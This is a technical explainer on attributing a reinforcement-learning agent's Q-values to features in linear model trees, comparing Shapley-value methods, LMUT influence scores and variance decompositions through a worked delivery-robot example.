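ELI5, a software library for explaining models, credits each feature that a tree tests with the resulting change in output score from parent node to child node. If the scores are averages, the parent's score is 9, the mean of the four delivery records used earlier to choose the robot's first split. The high-battery child's score is 16, the mean of its two records, so in state A the battery gets +7 for the split. The remaining 4 comes from the leaf's own formula, and all of it is due to distance, because the customer is 2 km closer than the leaf's average.

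These amounts depend on the order of the tests. Suppose an action is worth 1 if the battery is charged and the customer is near, and 0 otherwise, and that each condition holds in half of the states, independently of the other. If the tree tests the battery first, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, so the battery gets 0.25 and distance gets 0.5. A tree that tests distance first gives the same predictions but swaps the two amounts. Shapley values average over both orders and give each feature 0.375.

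### The nearest state with a different choice

Another approach is to look for the smallest change that would alter the agent's choice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, call this counterfactual explanation and distinguish it from methods that score each feature.

In state A, the robot would charge instead if its battery fell by 5, to 3. In state B, it would deliver if its battery rose by slightly more than 1. The weights inside state B's region would put that switch at a charge of 3.14, but the battery reaches the split first, at 3.

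In a larger tree, an analyst can find the closest point within each leaf's limits where a different action has the highest Q-value, then keep the closest of these points. With a separate tree for each action, the search has to cover the overlaps between leaves of different trees. Measuring distance also requires a common scale, so someone must decide how many kilometres count as much as one unit of charge.

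The method assumes that the new state is possible. If the robot has two battery sensors, the nearest change may be a fall in one reading while the other stays high, which would happen only if a sensor failed. The method also produces a threshold, so it does not divide a Q-value among the features.

### Shapley values over the whole tree

Shapley values can account for the splits when dividing the value among the features, if they are calculated from the whole tree instead of one leaf's formula. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) describes the version that compares a state with a single baseline. This version runs the model on mixed inputs, which take some features from the state and the rest from the baseline.

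Suppose the battery falls from 8 to 2 and the customer moves from 2 to 6 km away. The comparison needs four values of delivering:

| | Customer at 2 km | Customer at 6 km |
|---|---|---|
| Battery at 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Battery at 2 | 6 | −2 |

Changing the battery first lowers the value from 20 to 6, and changing the distance then lowers it to −2. In the other order, the value goes from 20 to 12 and then to −2. Either way, the battery is credited with −14 and the distance with −8, which add up to the actual change of −22.

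Using only the final region's weights would attribute −24 to the battery and −8 to distance. Their total, −32, is 10 lower than the actual change because the low-battery formula overstates the starting value by 10.

The same calculation on the contrast resolves the puzzle of state A. Deliver minus charge falls from 5 to −6, and the calculation credits −9 of that change to the battery and −2 to distance. The distance part comes entirely from the weights, while the battery part includes the jump at the split.

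When an agent has a separate tree for each action, as agents from LMUT do, an analyst can compute Shapley values for each tree separately, without listing the thousands of overlaps between the trees' regions. This works because Shapley values are additive, so the values for a contrast between two actions are the values for one action minus the values for the other, provided both use the same baseline.

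The two orders give the same credit in the robot's tree because distance has the same weight in both regions. In the small ReLU network, they give different credit. The network's value goes from 20 to −10, and the battery accounts for −14 of this change if it changes first and −22 if it changes second. Its Shapley value is the average, −18, which leaves −12 for distance. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between the two states, where battery and distance change together, and gives about −18.6 and −11.4. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, study how the choice of path affects the credit. Neither path is more correct in itself. Each relies on the model's outputs at states in between, even if the agent never visits them.

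Ordinary Integrated Gradients also misses the jumps at a tree's splits, because it only adds up slopes. For the robot's tree, it gives the battery −6.5 instead of −14, leaving out the −7.5 jump at the split. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to a broader range of functions, including those that arise in financial services.

### TreeSHAP with constant leaves

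Running every mixed input through a model soon becomes impractical, since 30 features produce over a billion combinations. TreeSHAP avoids this by using the structure of the tree. Its two versions treat unknown features differently.

The interventional version sends the state and the baseline down the tree together:

1. If both pass a test in the same way, they continue down the same branch.
2. If they differ, the algorithm follows both branches. It notes that one requires the tested feature to come from the state and the other requires it to come from the baseline.
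3. At each leaf, it divides the leaf's value v among the features on these two lists.

If reaching a leaf requires p features from the state and q from the baseline, each of the p features gains v(p − 1)!q!/(p + q)! and each of the q features loses v·p!(q − 1)!/(p + q)!. The remaining features get nothing from that leaf, because they cannot affect whether a mixed input reaches it. With several baselines, the algorithm averages the results. Chen and colleagues note in their review of Shapley algorithms that this method is exact and that its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree and the number of baselines.

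Suppose the robot's leaves for delivering held the constants 16 for a high battery and 2 for a low one. The battery would get +2 from the low leaf and −16 from the high one, for a total of −14. Distance would get zero, since no test uses it.

The path-dependent version needs no baselines. It uses the number of training records that passed through each node, as *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes. If the tree tests an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the records. In Yu and colleagues' weather tree, suppose the temperature is unknown on a clear day with little wind. Half of the weight goes to a leaf with a 50% chance of rain and half to one with 40%, so the prediction is 45%.

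These shares can be wrong if features are related. Suppose a tree first tests the robot's voltage sensor, and we know only that the charge is 2. The algorithm may send half the weight down the high-voltage branch, although a charge of 2 means the voltage must be low. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, trace the problem to an assumption about how the probabilities factor along the tree's paths, and find that the assumption causes a large bias when features are dependent. Because the result depends on the order of the tests, two trees that make identical predictions can also get different attributions.

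### TreeSHAP with linear leaves

Both of these versions assume constant leaves, as does Yu and colleagues' *Linear TreeShap*, where "linear" refers to the running time. Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees*, extend the interventional version to linear leaves. They point out that explaining a prediction by the leaf's coefficients alone ignores the features tested on the way to that leaf. Gjærum and colleagues' shares for the docking tree also ignore these features.

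With linear leaves, a feature can affect the output even if no test mentions it, so the algorithm has to update every feature in the leaf's formula. The robot's move from (8, 2) to (2, 6) produces these credits:

| Leaf | Battery | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Low battery | +2 | −4 |
| High battery | −16 | −4 |
| Total | −14 | −8 |

When the battery changes, the low-battery leaf starts to apply. Its formula gives 6 if the customer is still at 2 km and −2 if the distance has already changed, for an average of 2. The high-battery leaf stops applying, which removes 20 or 12 respectively, for an average of 16. The change in distance is worth −8 in either leaf, but each leaf applies during that change in only half of the orders in which the two features can change, so distance contributes −4 in each leaf.

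Zern and colleagues also avoid repeating the work for every baseline. They group the baselines that take the same branches and store each group's mean, which is enough because the leaves are linear. The number of updates per explained state can still triple with each additional level of the tree.

Zern and colleagues tested the method on gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. With 1,000 trees and a dataset of over 500,000 records, the grouping took about 6,100 seconds, after which 100 explanations took about 20 seconds. Using only a sample of the baselines takes less computation, but on one dataset the values from 100 baselines matched the full calculation with an average R² of only 0.79, compared with 0.98 for 1,000 baselines. A single LMUT is much smaller than these ensembles, so the method should be practical for it, although Zern and colleagues did not test it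 on reinforcement learning agents.

### Mixed inputs that cannot occur

Interventional values rely on the model's output for every mixed input. In the comparison above, a battery of 8 with a customer at 6 km is an ordinary state. But when one feature depends on another, the mixed inputs can include combinations that the agent will never meet.

Suppose the robot has a warning light that comes on whenever the charge is 3 or less, and its tree tests the light instead of the battery. Every real state keeps the same Q-values and the same choice. To explain the change from state A to state B, however, the algorithm also needs two impossible states, with these values for deliver minus charge:

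| | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| Battery at 8 | 5 | 17 (impossible) |
| Battery at 2 | 5 (impossible) | −4 |

If the battery changes first, it gets 0 and the light gets −9. If the light changes first, it gets +12 and the battery gets −21. The averages are −10.5 for the battery and +1.5 for the light. The warning light seems to favour delivering, although in the tree it only switches the robot to its low-battery formulas. This happens because changing the light first applies those formulas to a nearly full battery.

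*On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) analyses a similar case, a line with one slope for negative inputs and another for positive ones, where a second feature records the sign of the first. When the line's formula is extended to impossible combinations of input and sign, the change in slope affects the attributions even for negative inputs, where it plays no part in the prediction. A tree with constant leaves gives different attributions because it extrapolates with constant values instead. If the tree never tests the second feature, its attribution is zero.

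Rozenfeld's alternative first calculates Shapley values within each region, using only that region's states as baselines. It then assigns the difference between the region's average and a common reference value to the feature that causes the state to fall in that region. In the robot's low-battery region, the average value of delivering was −2, and state B's value of 6 came from adding +2 for the battery and +6 for distance. If the reference value is 10, the region's average differs from it by −12. The battery is assigned this difference, which changes its total from +2 to −10. The warning light gets no credit for the difference, because the battery causes it to come on.

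This removes the impossible combinations from the example, but it requires knowledge of cause and effect that the tree does not contain. Rozenfeld tried the method on about 680,000 French motor insurance policies, comparing drivers only with others of the same age. Drivers between 18 and 23 rarely have the best no-claims score because earning it takes years. The credit for that score changed substantially, but the credit for features other than the score and age stayed much the same. If several features together determine an agent's region, someone still has to decide how to divide the difference among them.

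### When the leaves are uncertain

So far the leaf values have been exact, but a fitted tree only estimates them. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, calculate how this uncertainty affects the attributions. With constant leaves and a fixed tree, a feature's Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf values:

φ_i = Σ a_i,ℓ w_ℓ

Here w_ℓ is the value of leaf ℓ. The coefficient a_i,ℓ depends on the tests, the state and the baselines, but not on the leaf values. In the robot's tree with constants of 2 and 16, the battery's coefficients are +1 for the low leaf and −1 for the high one. If the low leaf's value is between 1 and 3 and the high leaf's is between 15.5 and 16.5, the battery's attribution can be anywhere from −15.5 to −12.5.

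Zhu and colleagues study trees that predict the probability of a class. They obtain ranges for these probabilities by adding a few hypothetical records with unknown labels. If 20 of the 60 records in a leaf belong to the class, one extra record could make the share 20/61 or 21/61. The user chooses the total number of extra records. A pessimistic interval is based on the worst placement of these records, while an averaging interval is based on random placement.

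Zhu and colleagues apply this to a tree that predicts diabetes. For one patient with a non-diabetic prediction, the two largest attributions are 0.137 for blood glucose and 0.130 for body mass index, both against diabetes. With two extra records, the pessimistic intervals are 0.133 to 0.141 and 0.122 to 0.135. Because these intervals overlap, they do not rank one feature above the other, although both rank clearly above age, which is third. The averaging intervals for the two features do not overlap.

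Overlap between intervals is a cautious test, because the two extremes may require leaf values that cannot occur together. Zhu and colleagues note that a direct interval for the difference between two attributions would be more appropriate, but leave a detailed study to future work.

They also retrained their models on 100 resampled datasets and measured how much each attribution varied. The rank correlation between interval width and this variation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests, but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. One likely reason for the gap is that retraining can change a tree's splits, which the intervals hold fixed, and a forest averages out many of those changes. The single-tree figures are more relevant to an LMUT, which uses one tree per action.

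The method does not cover linear leaves, but the argument still applies because the attributions are also linear in each leaf's weights and intercept. The effect of an error then depends on the states being compared. In the robot's move from a battery of 8 to a battery of 2, an error of 0.1 in the low leaf's battery weight shifts the battery's attribution by 0.2, while the same error in the high leaf's weight shifts it by 0.8.

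## Adding up influence over all regions

A buyer who asks whether battery or distance matters more over the robot's working life wants one importance score per feature for the whole Q-function. In a model tree, a feature can affect Q-values by determining which region applies or through its weights inside the regions. Many published scores count one of these effects and omit much of the other.

### The LMUT influence score

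Liu and colleagues score a feature f at every node N that splits on it:

Inf(f, N) = (1 + w_f² / Σ w_j²) × (variance at N − average variance of N's children)

In the first bracket, w_f is the weight of f in the node's linear formula, and the sum runs over all features. The second bracket is the variance reduction that LMUT uses to choose its splits, with each child weighted by its number of records. The influence of f is the total over all nodes that split on f.

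A squared weight can't be negative or exceed the sum of all the squared weights, so the first bracket lies between 1 and 2, and the weights can at most double a score.

| Task | Feature | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Velocity | 376.86 |
| Mountain Car | Position | 171.28 |
| Cart Pole | Pole angle | 30541.54 |
| Cart Pole | Cart velocity | 8087.68 |
| Cart Pole | Cart position | 7171.71 |
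| Cart Pole | Pole velocity at tip | 2953.73 |

Liu and colleagues note that the top feature in each task matches the common understanding of that task. Both features would still rank first without the weight factor. The variance reductions for velocity must total at least half of 376.86, or about 188, which is still more than position's 171. The pole angle would stay first for the same reason, but cart velocity and cart position are close enough that the factor could have determined their order.

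The speed of the pole comes last, which is surprising because a pole that is falling fast needs a quick response. This may be because fast rotation is good or bad depending on which way the pole leans, so a split on speed alone does little to separate high Q-values from low ones.

The scores are in squared units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 would multiply the scores by 100, so the much larger figures for Cart Pole do not show that its features matter more. Liu and colleagues give one figure per feature without explaining how they combine the separate trees for each action.

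In Flappy Bird the features are pixels, and the researchers marked those with an influence above the average of 0.008. The most influential pixels are at the top left of the screen, where the bird is likely to be. The trees for this game had fewer than 600 leaves, and therefore fewer than 599 splits, so most of the 6,400 pixels must have zero influence. If the average includes those zeros, a pixel can exceed it with little influence. Neighbouring pixels also tend to change together, so after a split on one, the others can add no further information. The map is therefore better evidence about areas of the screen than about individual pixels.

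### Applying the formula to the robot

Suppose the robot's battery charge and distance are independent, and all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely. The battery is then at most 3 in 30% of states. Delivering is worth −2 on average in those states and 13.25 in the rest. The difference is 15.25, so the split reduces the variance by 0.3 × 0.7 × 15.25² = 48.8.

Before it splits, the root would hold the best single formula for all states, which is about 7.7 + 2.2b − 2d. The battery's weight factor is 1 + 2.2² / (2.2² + 2²) = 1.55, which gives it an influence of about 75.6. Distance has zero influence because no node splits on it, although it accounts for about 39% of the variance in the value of delivering.

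The weights in the score also come from the wrong formulas. Only nodes that split contribute, and the formulas at those nodes no longer make predictions. The robot's actual weights on the battery, 4 and 0.5, are not used.

The weight factor depends on the units as well:

| Units | Battery | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Battery from 0 to 10, distance in km | 75.6 | 0 |
| Battery from 0 to 10, distance in metres | 97.7 | 0 |
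| Battery in per cent, distance in km | 49.4 | 0 |

With distance in metres, the battery has almost all of the squared weight, so the weight factor rises from 1.55 to almost 2. Measuring the battery in per cent shrinks its weight instead. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation before squaring would remove this dependence on units.

Extra splits can change the ranking without changing any Q-values. LMUT's splitting criterion ignores the linear formulas, so it could split both of the robot's leaves again at a distance of 5 km and keep each leaf's formula on both sides of its split. Suppose each split reduces the variance at its node by 25. The weight factor for distance is 1.2 when the battery is low and 1.94 when it is high, so distance now scores 30 + 48.5 = 78.5 and ranks above the battery.

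Part of that total comes from counting every node equally, however few states reach it. Mean decrease in impurity, the usual measure for trees with constant leaves, multiplies each reduction by the share of records that reach the node. With this weighting, the two distance splits would contribute 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 25 = 25, the same as a single split on distance at the root.

*Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) proves that these weighted scores and the average variance left inside the leaves add up to the total variance. The sum of the scores therefore cannot exceed the total variance, and dividing it by the total variance gives the share that the tree explains. LMUT's scores have no such limit, because each further split in a small region of the input space can add as much as a split at the root.

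### Ice hockey and soccer

*Cracking the Black Box* (Sun, Davis and colleagues, 2020) fits linear model trees to neural networks that predict which team will score the next goal. The Q-values are probabilities, and the data cover more than seven million events from professional ice hockey and soccer. The paper's importance score drops LMUT's weight factor and sums only the variance reductions. For the value of a shot, the paper also reports how often the tree splits on each feature. A dash marks a feature outside the top ten.

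| Feature | Hockey: importance | Hockey: splits | Soccer: importance | Soccer: splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time remaining | 0.0594 | 248 | 0.00711 | 36 |
| Position along the playing area | 0.02646 | 153 | 0.00015 | 28 |
| Shot blocked | 0.02016 | 12 | 0.01524 | 1 |
| Home team has possession | 0.00629 | 1 | – | – |
| Angle to the goal | 0.00164 | 32 | – | – |
| Distance to the goal | – | – | 0.00144 | 31 |

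The number of splits is a poor guide to importance. In hockey, one split on which team has possession has almost four times the influence of 32 splits on the angle. *Data-Driven Action-Value Functions for Evaluating Players in Professional Team Sports* (Liu, 2020) gives a more extreme example from a hockey tree with constant leaves. The puck's position along the rink has 11,797 splits and a score of 0.007, while the manpower situation one event earlier has 93 splits and a score of 0.070. A tree can keep splitting a continuous feature into smaller intervals, but it soon runs out of ways to split a feature with only a few values.

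The hockey scores also show that, without node weighting, influence scores can add up to more than the total variance of the Q-values. That variance is roughly 0.019, the squared error of a model that always predicts the average. The top ten features' scores add up to 0.162, more than eight times as much. The scores can rank the features, but they can't be read as shares of what the network has learned.

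In soccer, the split on whether the shot is blocked is at the root, so it applies to every record. Its score of 0.01524 is about 82% of the total variance. However, a player finds out whether a shot is blocked only after taking it, so the feature cannot help anyone decide whether to shoot.

Sun and colleagues attribute the high score for time remaining to the falling chance of another goal as a game nears its end. That lowers the value of every action, so it need not affect the choice between them. Liu's thesis allows a rough check because it also fits trees to an action's impact, which is how much the action changes the team's chance of scoring the next goal. Time remaining has a score of 0.817 in the tree for Q-values but 0.024 in the tree for the impact of shots, where the distance to the goal along the rink has the highest score, 0.663. The comparison is not exact because the first tree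 covers all actions and the second covers only shots.

A tree fitted to an early version of the hockey network also helped find an error. It split often on event duration, which hockey experts found implausible. Sun and colleagues traced this to their data processing, which had leaked information into the duration feature and made it correlate strongly with the Q-values. A crude count of splits was enough because the experts only had to notice a feature that should not have mattered.

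### Scores that depend on the order of the splits

Weighting the nodes does not fix every problem with variance reduction. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* compares two small trees that predict a patient's risk from two symptoms. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common:

| | Neither | Fever only | Cough only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
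| Model B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Model B is model A with an extra 10 points for a cough, so cough matters more in model B. But model A splits on fever first and model B splits on cough first, which changes the scores:

| Score | Cough in A | Cough in B | Fever in A | Fever in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted variance reduction | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Unweighted variance reduction | 1,600 | 625 | 400 | 1,600 |
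| Number of splits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 |

Cough's score drops under the first three measures, even though the model relies on cough more. The paper calls such measures inconsistent. The drop is largest for unweighted variance reduction, the version in LMUT's formula.

The two symptoms have identical roles in model A, but one has twice the weighted score of the other. As with ELI5's credits, the symptom tested later gets the higher score, and testing cough first would swap the two scores.

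Scornet reaches a similar conclusion about features that interact. When a model multiplies features together, their importance is not well defined for a single tree. Stable scores require averaging over many trees, but LMUT has only one per action. Trees are also more likely to split on correlated features, which then get higher scores than independent ones. If the features are independent and their effects add together, the weighted score estimates the variance that each feature contributes.

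### Counts, average weights and contributions

Cubist, the descendant of M5 that came closest to ORCAID, reports two percentages for each feature. One gives the share of cases in which the feature appears in a rule's conditions, and the other the share in which it appears in the linear formulas. *Cubist Regresion Models*, a guide to the software, applies it to 2,344 house sales in Ames:

| Feature | In conditions | In formulas |
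|---|---|---|
| Year built | 80% | 97% |
| Living area | 76% | 100% |
| Neighbourhood | 74% | – |
| Lot area | – | 90% |
| Total rooms above ground | – | 89% |

LMUT's formula would give lot area a score of zero because no rule tests it. A summary based on weights would also give neighbourhood zero, because neighbourhood affects the price only by determining which pricing formula applies. Cubist shows both features because it reports use in rule conditions and use in formulas in separate columns. Some software combines the columns into a single score, which no longer shows how each feature is used.

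These percentages count a tiny weight as much as a huge one, so they do not measure the size of an effect. They also include formulas missing from the printed rules, because Cubist blends each prediction with those of formulas higher up the tree.

Averaging a feature's weights over all states takes their size into account. The robot's battery weight for delivering is 4 in 30% of states and 0.5 in the rest, an average of 1.55, while distance has a weight of −2 everywhere. However, the average leaves out the jump in value at the split between regions. The value of delivering rises by 23 between an empty and a full battery, or 2.3 per unit, and the jump accounts for 7.5 of the 23. Weights with opposite signs in different regions can also cancel out in the average.

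The mean absolute contribution avoids the cancellation by averaging the absolute value of weight times input over the visited states. It is 4.1 for battery and 10 for distance when inputs are measured from zero, and 1.5 and 5 when they are measured from each region's mean. Neither version includes the jump.

Shapley values over the whole tree include the jump. Beechey and colleagues proved that the signed average of these values over the agent's own states is zero, so a summary has to use absolute values or squares. For delivering, the battery has a mean absolute Shapley value of 6.4, and distance has 5.0.

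| Summary for delivering | Battery | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| LMUT influence | 75.6 | 0 |
| Weighted variance reduction | 48.8 | 0 |
| States in which a split tests the feature | 100% | 0% |
| States in which the formula uses the feature | 100% | 100% |
| Mean weight | 1.55 | −2 |
| Mean absolute contribution from zero | 4.1 | 10 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 6.4 | 5.0 |

All seven rows describe the same Q-function over the same states. Distance ranges from irrelevant to more than twice as important as the battery.

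Beechey and colleagues (2023) describe another way to obtain a global score, which credits features for making predictions more accurate. An observer who knows neither of the robot's features can only predict the average value of delivering, with a mean squared error of 86.5. Learning the battery level reduces the error by 53.2, and learning the distance reduces it by 33.3, whichever is learned first. Together, the two reductions account for all of the variance.

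### Dividing the variance between splits and weights

The same division can be made more informative by separating the battery's split from its weights. The total variance of any quantity equals the variance between regions plus the average variance within them. If region r holds a share p_r of the states and has a mean of m_r, and m is the overall mean, then

Var(Q) = Σ p_r (m_r − m)² + Σ p_r Var_r(Q)

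The first sum depends only on the regions' averages. The second comes from the linear formulas, and if the features are independent within a region, it separates further:

Var_r(Q) = Σ w_j,r² Var_r(x_j)

Changing a feature's units or its zero point has no effect on these terms.

Since the robot has only one split and its features are independent, all of the variance between regions belongs to the battery. We can apply the identity to the value of delivering or, to get closer to the choice, to the contrast between delivering and charging:

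| | Battery split | Battery weights | Distance weights | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 48.8 (56%) | 4.3 (5%) | 33.3 (39%) | 86.5 |
| Deliver minus charge | 24.3 (83%) | 2.8 (9%) | 2.1 (7%) | 29.1 |

Distance's influence falls from 39% to 7% because distance lowers the value of both actions by similar amounts, which mostly cancel when one value is subtracted from the other. Anyone who ranked the features by their influence on the value of delivering would greatly overestimate how much distance affects the margin between the actions.

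The contrast has to be calculated state by state. Subtracting one action's tree scores from the other's does not work, because the variance of a difference is not generally the difference between the variances. The battery split reduces the variance by 48.8 for delivering and by 4.3 for charging. Subtracting these figures gives 44.5, but the split reduces the variance of the contrast by 24.3.

Distance affects the robot's choice even less often than 7% of the time. Changing the distance can reverse the decision only when the battery is between about 2.86 and 3, which happens in 1.4% of the states.

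If features are correlated within a region, the variance of the formula has an extra term for each pair of features, 2w_i w_j Cov_r(x_i, x_j), which belongs to neither feature alone. Suppose the robot accepts more distant customers when its battery is fuller, giving battery and distance a correlation of 0.5 in the high-battery region. For delivering, the battery's own term is 1.0 and distance's is 33.3, but their shared term is −5.8 because a fuller battery partly offsets the effect of a longer trip. The variance is therefore 28.5, less than the distance term alone. Reporting the shared term separately is safer than including it in one feature's score.

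Correlation can also cause a split on one feature to get credit for another feature's influence. If customers are closer in low-battery states, distance accounts for part of the difference between the regions' averages, even though the split uses only the battery.

### Choosing which states to count

Every figure for the robot so far assumes that all battery levels are equally common. In practice, that depends on when the robot recharges. Suppose only the share of low-battery states changes, while the Q-function and the spread of battery levels within each region stay the same. The variance of deliver minus charge then divides as follows:

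| Low-battery states | Battery split | Battery weights | Distance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| 30% | 83% | 9% | 7% |
| 5% | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| 1% | 34% | 3% | 63% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |

For a robot that recharges early, distance looks like the main influence, and the battery may show no influence at all. This accurately describes what varies during the robot's normal work, but removing the battery sensor on that basis would be dangerous, because the robot avoids low-battery states by monitoring its battery.

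Beechey and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of states as part of the question a summary answers. A summary could cover the agent's whole experience, concentrate on important states, or include only states in which a feature has a certain value. Shapley values can also explain outcomes, meaning how the agent's return from a state would change if it had to act there without some of the features. Beechey and colleagues point out that the averages of these values over the agent's own states need not be zero. Whether such an average is a useful summary remains an open question.

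The states the agent visits are the natural choice for learning what drives its everyday behaviour, but the result depends on when recording starts and stops. Gjærum and colleagues calculate their shares for one state at a time. If those shares were averaged over a whole docking run, whatever matters at the berth would get more weight the longer the simulation continued after the ship arrived.

Random states cover situations that the agent normally avoids, which helps when conditions might change. But many of them may be impossible, and the network's Q-values can be unreliable in states unlike those it trained on. LMUT's training data mix the two kinds of state, so its influence scores describe that mixture rather than the states a fully trained agent would visit.

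Professional players seldom shoot from far away, so a tree fitted only to real shots has little chance to learn that distance matters. Sun and colleagues therefore added situations in which a player had done something else, such as passing, and used the network to estimate the value of a shot there. They expected many of these shots to have low values, which would help the tree learn what makes a situation good for shooting. Adding these situations can raise the importance of distance to the goal even though the network stays the same.

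Rare but critical states need deliberate attention because they have little effect on any average over visits. One option is to sample them more often, as in the first row of the table, where half of the states have a low battery. The resulting percentages describe the sample, not the mix of states the robot meets in operation, so a report should state how its author chose the states.

Another option is to give separate figures for each region. When the battery is above 3, distance accounts for all the variance in the robot's margin between delivering and charging. When the battery is at 3 or below, its level accounts for 82% of the variance and distance for 18%. These figures do not depend on how often the robot runs low, but they do depend on which states it visits within each region. They also leave out the effect of crossing the split, which has to be reported separately.

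## Why weights from different regions are hard to compare

Comparing a feature's weights across regions shows only how the effect of one extra unit differs. For delivering, the robot's battery has a weight of 4 when the charge is low and 0.5 when it is high, so one extra unit of charge changes the Q-value eight times as much on a low charge. The same ratio may not hold for how much the battery moves the Q-values overall or how often it changes a choice, because regions differ in more than their weights, and their boundaries can depend on chance in training.

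### When a feature varies more in one region

Suppose the battery has a weight of 4 in region 1, where its standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the mean) is 0.5, and a weight of 1 in region 2, where its standard deviation is 3.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the battery | 0.5 | 3 |
| Weight × standard deviation | 2 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the Q-value | 2.5 | 6 |
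| Standardised coefficient | 0.8 | 0.5 |

An extra unit of charge adds more in region 1, but a typical difference in charge adds more in region 2. Social scientists often divide the effect of a typical difference by the standard deviation of the outcome. This gives the standardised coefficient in the last row, which is again larger in region 1.

Researchers have argued for decades about using standardized regression coefficients to compare groups of people, which raises the same problem as comparing regions. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* traces the criticism back to 1961. Kim and Mueller (1976), in *Standardized and Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis*, advised against using them to compare causal relationships across populations. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) called using them a fallacy in *The fallacy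 of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*.

*How Not to Lie with Statistics* (King, 1986) shows that a single added record can change a standardised coefficient without changing the slope. Three records produce a slope of 0.25 and a standardised coefficient of 0.50. Adding a fourth record, on the fitted line but far from the others, leaves the slope at 0.25 but raises the standardised coefficient to 0.98. King objects that the standardised coefficient mixes the relationship with the spread of the feature, when researchers usually want to know the relationship, or at least to see the two separately.

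The same thing can happen to the robot. Each extra kilometre lowers the value of delivering by 2 in both regions. But if the robot accepts only nearby customers when its battery is low, distance might have a standard deviation of 1 km in the low-battery region and 3 km in the other. Multiplying the same weight by these standard deviations gives −2 and −6.

Standardising also has defenders. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, recommends it as a routine aid for reading a single model. Dividing by two standard deviations makes the weights of numeric features roughly comparable with those of yes-or-no features, but Gelman accepts that this does not solve the problem of comparing different datasets. King allows exceptions for measures with no natural unit, such as some psychological scales. *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable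 Than Causal Inference* (King, 1991) also accepts that a critic, Robert Luskin, had appropriately qualified several of King's original points.

The safest practice is to print each Q-function weight next to its feature's standard deviation in the same region. If a chart needs a common scale, dividing each feature by its standard deviation over all states preserves the order of that feature's weights across regions.

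### Splitting a feature makes it look less important

When a tree splits on a feature, it can shrink that feature's spread within each region. Suppose the value of delivering rises by 2 per unit of battery charge and falls by 1 per kilometre of distance, and both features are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 10. Charge then accounts for a variance of 33.3 and distance for 8.3. If a tree divides charge into four equal ranges but keeps the same formula in all of them, charge accounts for only 2.1 within each range, while distance still accounts for 8.3.

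A reader who looked at any one region alone would rank distance first. By the variance identity from the previous section, the rest of the battery's influence is now in the differences between the regions' averages. With k equal ranges, the variance due to the battery's weight within each range falls to 1/k² of the original.

The weight also becomes harder to estimate. If features are independent, the standard error of a weight, its typical estimation error, is approximately

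standard error = s / (σ√n)

where s is the scatter of the Q-values around the formula, σ is the feature's standard deviation and n is the number of records. Dividing a feature into k ranges divides σ by k and n by k, so the standard error grows by a factor of k√k. With 400 records and a scatter of 1, it is 0.017 for the undivided battery and 0.14 for each of four ranges. Narrower regions often fit better, which reduces s and offsets some of this loss. Still, the features that a tree splits most often tend to have the least reliable weights.

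In an LMUT, a leaf also starts with its parent's weights. If a feature hardly varies inside the leaf, the data there can't correct that feature's weight much, so the weight may still describe the parent's larger region.

A feature that never varies is the extreme case. Soemers and colleagues point out that in noughts and crosses, a feature that tests for an empty destination is always on, because every legal move ends on an empty square. The feature adds the same amount to every action's value, so its weight could be any number without affecting play.

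Multiplying a weight by the width of the feature's range gives the largest effect the feature can have within the region. In the four-range example, this is 5 for the battery and 10 for distance. For a feature with many splits, a curve across all the regions is more useful than a list of weights. In this example, the curve would show the value rising by 20 between an empty and a full battery.

### When the direction changes

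Suppose rotation speed in Cart Pole has a weight of +2 when the pole is swinging back upright and −2 when it is falling further, and each case covers half of the states. The average weight is zero, which makes speed look irrelevant. The average absolute weight is 2, the same as if speed were equally helpful in every state.

Reporting both averages is better. If the average weight is 1 and the average absolute weight is 2, the positive weights contribute (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 to the average and the negative weights subtract (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. For example, the weight could be +2 in three quarters of the states and −2 in the rest. But the reader still needs to know what determines the sign, in this case whether the pole is swinging back upright or falling further.

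Squaring also hides whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) considers a function that equals x₂ when x₁ is at least 0 and −x₂ otherwise. The paper measures a feature's importance as the squared change in the prediction when the feature is unknown. Both features score x₂² on both sides of the boundary, so an algorithm that groups states by their scores cannot find the two regions. Adding the signed changes to the scores separates the regions. LMUT's influence score squares its weights, so it cannot show that a weight changes sign between regions either.

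### When features are correlated differently

Two regions can have the same formula but different patterns in their data. Suppose delivering is worth 10 + 2b − 2d in both, where b is battery charge and d is distance in km. In region 1, charge and distance are unrelated. In region 2, the robot accepts customers who are on average 1 km further away for every extra unit of charge.

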